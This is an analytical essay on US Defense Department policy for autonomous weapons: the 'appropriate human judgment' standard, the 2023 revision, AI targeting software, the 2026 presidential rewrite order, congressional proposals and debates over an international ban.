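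Tan reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness as deliberate, arguing that the right level of judgment depends on where a weapon operates. This makes sense, because a single rule would be too strict for some situations or too loose for others. A sailor under missile attack on the open sea has seconds to act and probably no civilians nearby, while a commander sending a drone over a town may have hours to plan and thousands of civilians to consider. But the Pentagon could still give examples of appropriate human judgment without setting a universal rule. In 2023 it defined "specific target group" largely by listing cases that count and cases that do not.

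The standard's flexibility may also weaken it over time. In *A human touch*, a study of how the directive was drafted, Saxon (2016) found the policy "somewhat vague". The drafters defined autonomous weapons by their ability to select and engage targets in order to focus on lethality, where human judgment and the law of war both apply. Saxon predicted that faster technology, and the pressure to exploit it for military advantage, would eventually make the standard "ineffective and irrelevant". This is plausible because a standard that adjusts to the time available will require less judgment as weapons get faster.

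Campaigners and many governments prefer the term "meaningful human control". In its 2023 assessment, Human Rights Watch called on states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, and to require meaningful control over all others. It preferred "control" because the word covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to restrain a weapon. Tan considers this term just as ambiguous as the directive's, and the example of the dozen weapons supports that view, since neither phrase sets a maximum number.

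The campaigners' proposal and the directive differ mainly in how they treat weapons that leave humans a very small role. The proposal would prohibit any weapon without meaningful human control. Under the directive, reviewers could decide that very little judgment was appropriate for a particular weapon and approve it. Governments are still arguing over the two phrases in treaty talks, and a 2026 Senate bill would define human judgment.

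### The new wording of 2023

Horowitz said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that one aim of the revised directive was to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand it the same way. Another official, in an account published by DoD ManTech, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch thought several of the clarifications had weakened the standards.

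The 2012 directive said that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, while the 2023 version says they will provide "sufficient confidence" of this. Human Rights Watch called the new phrase weaker and said the sentence implies that a weapon is robust enough once the tests are done. It reported no Pentagon explanation for the change. The new phrase is weaker but also more honest, and it fits the critics' own 2013 argument that tests cannot guarantee good behaviour. The practical effect is probably small, because the section on testing still gives its purpose as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

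Numerical thresholds would matter more than either phrase, but the new directive sets none. Instead, it tells the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It also limits the adaptive adversaries in the tests to those "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". That limit makes the testing requirement easier to meet, which partly answers the complaint that it was unworkable, but it also lets testers leave out tactics they consider far-fetched.

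Human Rights Watch objected more strongly to the new definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 directive defined it as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, and the 2023 version changed this to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the Pentagon would no longer try to prevent a weapon from damaging infrastructure on which civilians depend, though it would still try to prevent one from targeting a civilian. A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition to cover anything a weapon targeted that it was not designed to target.

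Neither account is quite right. Both versions of the definition also include "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", so serious incidental harm to civilians still counts. Human Rights Watch quoted that clause in its 2013 critique but left it out when it later compared the two versions. The new definition does seem slightly narrower, since the old wording could cover even minor damage to things near a target. But the senior reviewers must now also check that a weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets".

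Under a related addition, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not eliminating the risk "by never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch answered that never engaging is sometimes the right choice, such as when a weapon lacks meaningful human control or targets people. The addition makes explicit a trade-off already present in the 2012 standard and leaves "acceptable" undefined.

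The revision also removed several references to "control", including the 2012 text's warning of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An official told campaigners that the Pentagon had cut the word for technical accuracy, and because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch linked the change to American objections to the word in international meetings, which the official's answer makes plausible. But the deleted phrase was about hackers, not an operator's authority over a weapon, and the new text still requires protection against "unauthorized parties interfering" with the system. The new text also uses the word in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, whose operator must keep control over the selection of targets.

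One change that Human Rights Watch welcomed without reservation requires a weapon to keep each engagement within the intended geographic area as well as the intended time. A decade earlier, Schmitt and Thurnher had described the same kind of limit as legally necessary for weapons that cannot recognise civilians. Under the 2012 wording, the Army's drone could have followed a truck into a town, as long as it attacked within the intended time.

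The revision also added requirements for AI. It incorporated five ethical principles that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020 (Breaking Defense, 2023). One requires the Pentagon to be able to switch off a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The technology must also be transparent, auditable and explainable to the relevant personnel. Scharre connected this rule to deep learning systems, which are often opaque and hard to explain. Before a weapon is fielded, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct faults that appear in use.

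### When software chooses the targets

All these standards apply to weapons, but much of the judgment in a modern attack takes place before anyone fires one. In *Defining Autonomy* (CSIS, 2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. Both armies are turning to software that combines sensor feeds, assigns tasks and may eventually direct thousands of drones at once. An operator could then have to supervise far more than the dozen weapons in the critics' example.

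Suppose such a program searches video from hundreds of drones, ranks fifty vehicles as targets and shows an officer the top five. The officer approves all five and missiles destroy them. Each missile is semi-autonomous, like the tap-to-confirm drone, because a person selected its target. Yet the officer may know only what the program displayed about the vehicles. The directive does not say whether approving the program's list is an appropriate level of judgment. An article on the Australian Army website The Cove says that authorising such attacks takes a matter of seconds, and that Australia's coalition partners use three different policy formulas for the human role.

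Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to count software as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They argue that this follows from the existing definition, which depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. But the 2023 directive expressly excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so the Pentagon could treat a targeting program as outside the policy. Their proposal would close that gap for programs that launch attacks themselves, but it is less clear whether it covers the program in the example, which only recommends attacks. At one point CSIS would cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", a phrase broad enough to include much ordinary military software.

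Tan favours a more modest update, in which the Pentagon would explain how its existing categories apply to current weapons and say where AI that plans or recommends attacks belongs. Tan points to the war in Iran, where AI has already automated or advised on steps before and after weapons are fired. He expects growing pressure on definitions centred on the individual weapon. Clearer categories would help, but the officer with five targets on a screen would still need to know how much checking the standard requires.

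## Expiry, reach and exports: the case for a permanent ban

Human Rights Watch and the clinic also objected that the directive could expire, bound only the Defense Department, and did not rule out US sales of autonomous weapons abroad. Better drafting of the waivers and standards would not have resolved these objections.

### The expiry date

Section 7 of the 2012 directive gave the Pentagon five years to reissue the policy, cancel it or certify that it was still current. Otherwise it would expire on 21 November 2022, ten years after it took effect. Human Rights Watch and the clinic doubted that the Pentagon would renew it. They thought officials might use a waiver to develop lethal autonomous weapons and then find it hard to give up something they had paid for. Other countries might also deploy such weapons first and convince American officials that they had to follow. The two groups named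 China and Russia as countries already investing in unmanned systems.

The directive did not lapse. In May 2017, six months before the five-year deadline, the Department of Defense published an amended text and described the changes as "administrative". Most of them updated job titles and references, but the amended text no longer contains the expiry clause. It gives only the effective date, November 2012. Human Rights Watch later wrote that the Pentagon had reissued the policy for another five years, although the 2017 text sets no time limit.

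A separate rule requires the Pentagon to update or cancel every directive within ten years. The time limit was therefore more a routine administrative deadline than a sign that the Pentagon saw its restraint on autonomous weapons as temporary. The Pentagon issued the replacement on 25 January 2023, about two months after the ten years ran out. Michael Horowitz told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release, according to Breaking Defense. An official article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), cited new technology, a reorganised department and a changed security environment, and said that the core of the policy was unchanged. These reasons explain what the Pentagon revised and are compatible with Horowitz's explanation of the timing.

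So the critics' prediction was wrong for the first decade, but the policy was easy to keep during that time because the Pentagon had no publicly known lethal autonomous weapon to give up.

A stronger test of the argument about money already spent may come soon. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by October 2027 and that the services must create career fields for robotics. A command with its own budget and career officers would have reasons to resist new limits on its weapons. But the memo refers to "unmanned" capabilities, and many unmanned weapons are remotely piloted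 or semi-autonomous, which the directive already allows without senior review.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and required a review every year. There was no public sign of an updated directive by early December, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force.

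The memorandum does not list specific changes, but it requires the update to take account of the rapid progress of AI, respect the chain of command and follow the administration's general policy on AI in national security. That policy could loosen or tighten the directive. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who wants to move quickly could treat the senior review as one of those barriers. It also requires rigorous testing and AI that is "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An officer could meet that definition without approving any attack in advance, and the memorandum never mentions human judgment over the use of force.

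The memorandum's opening section says that competitors have deployed autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and that earlier American administrations slowed adoption with bureaucracy. This is close to the reasoning that Human Rights Watch and the clinic had predicted in 2013. However, the memorandum uses this reasoning to justify faster adoption of AI in general, and it keeps the directive.

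Some members of Congress feared the update would weaken the policy. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon was considering, and had received no answer when NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, published *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and Human Rights Watch made the same mistake in 2013. Horowitz was less worried than Gallego because he trusted the military to want weapons that work reliably.

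A president can order a new directive at any time, which is a larger weakness than the one the critics worried about, that the Pentagon would let the directive lapse. Their broader point that a directive "by its very nature" cannot guarantee long-term protection applies to both. The yearly review is also a regular opportunity to loosen or tighten the rules. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months, which is a practical reason to revise it often.

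### Other agencies and foreign buyers

The directive applies to the whole Defense Department, including the armed services, the military commands and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency, but not to the CIA. Human Rights Watch and the clinic singled out the CIA because it had carried out drone strikes while disclosing little about its rules of engagement or its responsibility for civilian deaths. They did not know whether the CIA could fund the development of fully autonomous weapons, but they expected the same problems of secrecy and accountability if it could.

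If the CIA wanted the hypothetical drone that hunts vehicles without an operator's approval, it would not need the agreement of the Pentagon's reviewers. The new duty to tell the defence committees about waivers would not apply either, because there would be no requirement to waive. The congressional intelligence committees, however, oversee the agency separately.

The directive could not have closed this gap, because a deputy secretary of defence has no authority over the CIA. A president does, and could have used NSPM-11 to close it. The White House addressed the memorandum to the CIA's director among others, ordered a common policy on AI in national security systems, and told the intelligence agencies to bring their own rules into line and review them every year. But it asked only the Pentagon for a policy on autonomous weapons. The gap therefore remains on the public record, though the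 memorandum also promised a classified annex, so the CIA may have rules that the public cannot see.

By 2023 Human Rights Watch had widened this objection, complaining that no government-wide policy covered autonomous weapons in policing, border control and other settings outside war. The 2013 critique had not discussed these uses.

The directive deals with exports only briefly. Paragraph 4.e requires sales and transfers to follow "existing technology security and foreign disclosure requirements and processes", and Enclosure 4 makes the under secretary for policy responsible for approving the Pentagon's position on them. The critics argued that if officials approved a lethal autonomous weapon for American use, they might also be able to export it, and the United States would then lose exclusive control of it. Hostile groups could buy the weapon, or capture and copy it, and an abusive ruler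 could use it for the kind of repression *Losing Humanity* had warned about.

Human Rights Watch overstates the case in saying that the directive "makes possible" this spread. Under paragraph 4.e, exports go through the ordinary process, in which officials can refuse a sale. The bigger problem is that the paragraph does not require buyers to adopt American tactics or exercise any particular level of human judgment, although officials might attach such conditions to a sale. A fire-and-forget missile that counts as semi-autonomous only because of the tactics American crews use could therefore work as an autonomous weapon for a foreign air force that uses other tactics.

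A stricter export rule would not stop an enemy from capturing and copying a weapon that American forces had used in battle. Only not building the weapon would prevent that, which helps explain why the critics wanted to ban production as well as use. The 2023 directive moved the export rule to section 1.2(e) but kept its substance. Human Rights Watch repeated that the policy did nothing to curb proliferation.

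### What a statute would change

Congress could protect parts of the directive from a quick rewrite by putting them into law. Committees in both chambers proposed something similar in the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into statute and require "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons, stop them and take manual control. The weapons would have to give operators adequate data and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses, and it could not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft also urges the department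 to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it does not discourage autonomous weapons in general.

Opinions differ on whether this settles how much judgment is appropriate. The Arms Control Association describes the list of features as an elaboration of the principle, while NOTUS reported that the text does not explain what human judgment would look like. The list specifies design features, but not how much attention a person must give each attack. The operator in the 2013 critique who watches a dozen weapons would have a way to stop each one, but might not have time to use it.

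A bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's text largely follows, comes closer to what the critics asked for. Even without a general rule, the defence secretary would have to categorise each weapon by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to military personnel and civilians (Office of Senator Coons, 2026).

Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon's director of operational testing must ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries. The administration's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds, which could make this requirement hard to meet.

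Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that a House Armed Services Committee draft would tell the Pentagon to revise the directive. The revised directive would cover AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including operational planning and the choice of targets. The program that ranks fifty vehicles and shows an officer the top five would fall under the policy for the first time. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group, called this a "big change". He said that conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another's work, but that it is almost impossible to trace how an AI system reached its plan. Retired Air Force general Bill Bender agreed that Congress should oversee such software, but expected Congress to struggle to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the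 software improved.

Neither proposal was law in early December 2026. Democrats blocked the Senate's bill in July over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version 216 to 212 on 22 July. According to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026), House leaders also arranged to attach a disputed voter-identification measure before sending the bill to the Senate. In December Congress was still deciding what to include, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

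The Senate text would address the objection about expiry most fully, because a defence secretary could no longer abolish the review by issuing a new directive. It would partly address the complaint about vague terms. But it regulates the Pentagon, so it would still not cover the CIA, and none of its reported provisions deals with arms sales. It would also make permanent a system for approving lethal autonomous weapons, whereas the critics had asked for a permanent ban.

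### The ban and its opponents

Human Rights Watch and the clinic proposed that the United States first prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, with no waivers, and then lead other countries towards a binding treaty. The national ban would need the treaty's support. If American restraint would give way once rivals deployed these weapons, a ban would come under the same pressure as the directive, and Congress could repeal it. Human Rights Watch and the clinic accepted this, writing that only rules "binding on all nations" could hope to protect civilians in the long term.

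Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that a treaty of this kind would fail. Weapons become autonomous gradually, as engineers automate one function after another, so no step is the obvious one to prohibit. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a ban when the difference between a permitted weapon and a forbidden one may lie in the software. The countries most likely to obey would be those that already took the laws of war seriously. Anderson and Waxman added that a ban could cost lives if machines proved more precise than frightened or angry soldiers. They preferred to apply the existing laws of war and let countries develop common standards over time, with the United States taking the lead.

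The hypothetical drone illustrates the enforcement problem. The proposed ban would allow it as semi-autonomous if a setting makes an operator tap each target, and prohibit it otherwise. An inspector looking at the drone on the ground may be unable to tell whether it has that setting.

Campaigners had answers to some of these objections. A footnote in the 2013 critique says the ban would not cover all autonomous robotics, or even all autonomous weapons, so civilian research and missile defences could continue. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent, because it outlawed one use of lasers but left armies free to use them for other purposes, such as guiding bombs. *Making the Case* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and the clinic, also argues that a treaty stigmatises a weapon and so puts pressure on countries that refuse to join.

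The ban on blinding lasers shows that governments can agree to ban a weapon before armies use it widely. It is weaker evidence that they would comply with a ban on autonomous weapons, because armies could give up blinding lasers with little military disadvantage, while a country that gave up autonomous weapons might expect to lose battles to one that had not. The risk of an arms race is therefore a reason for a treaty, but it also makes one harder to get. Anderson and Waxman's claim about precision is weaker as an argument against all restrictions, because it depends on machines that can tell civilians from fighters, and a country could refuse to field machines that cannot.

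### From a single ban to a mixed treaty

By 2023 Human Rights Watch had replaced its call for a single ban with a proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. It and the clinic urged the United States to adopt the same combination in national law covering the whole government.

The 2013 proposal would have banned the vehicle-hunting drone because nobody approves its targets. The 2023 proposal might allow it, since it attacks vehicles, provided that limits on its area, time and targets gave its commander meaningful control. But the 2023 proposal is stricter about weapons that target people. The 2013 ban covered only weapons with little or no supervision, so it probably would not have applied to a closely supervised sentry gun that selects people as targets. The 2023 proposal would prohibit that gun regardless of supervision.

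This partly answers Anderson and Waxman's objection. Governments would no longer need a single dividing line between automatic and autonomous machines, and an inspector may find it easier to check what a weapon attacks than how much is left to its software. But governments would still have to agree on what counts as meaningful control, and a sensor that recognises trucks might need only new software to recognise people.

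Countries began formal diplomatic work on these weapons in November 2013, seven months after the critique, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes the blinding-laser protocol. Nearly a decade later, Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 countries that considered a new treaty necessary, urgent and achievable. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called weapons that attack people by themselves "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable". The United States opposed negotiating new law and preferred voluntary commitments, but its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support.

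In November 2023 the convention's members instructed a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so any member, including the United States, can block a binding treaty there. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. That would remove the veto, but the treaty would not bind countries that didn't join, and the critics' arms-race argument depends on what those countries do.
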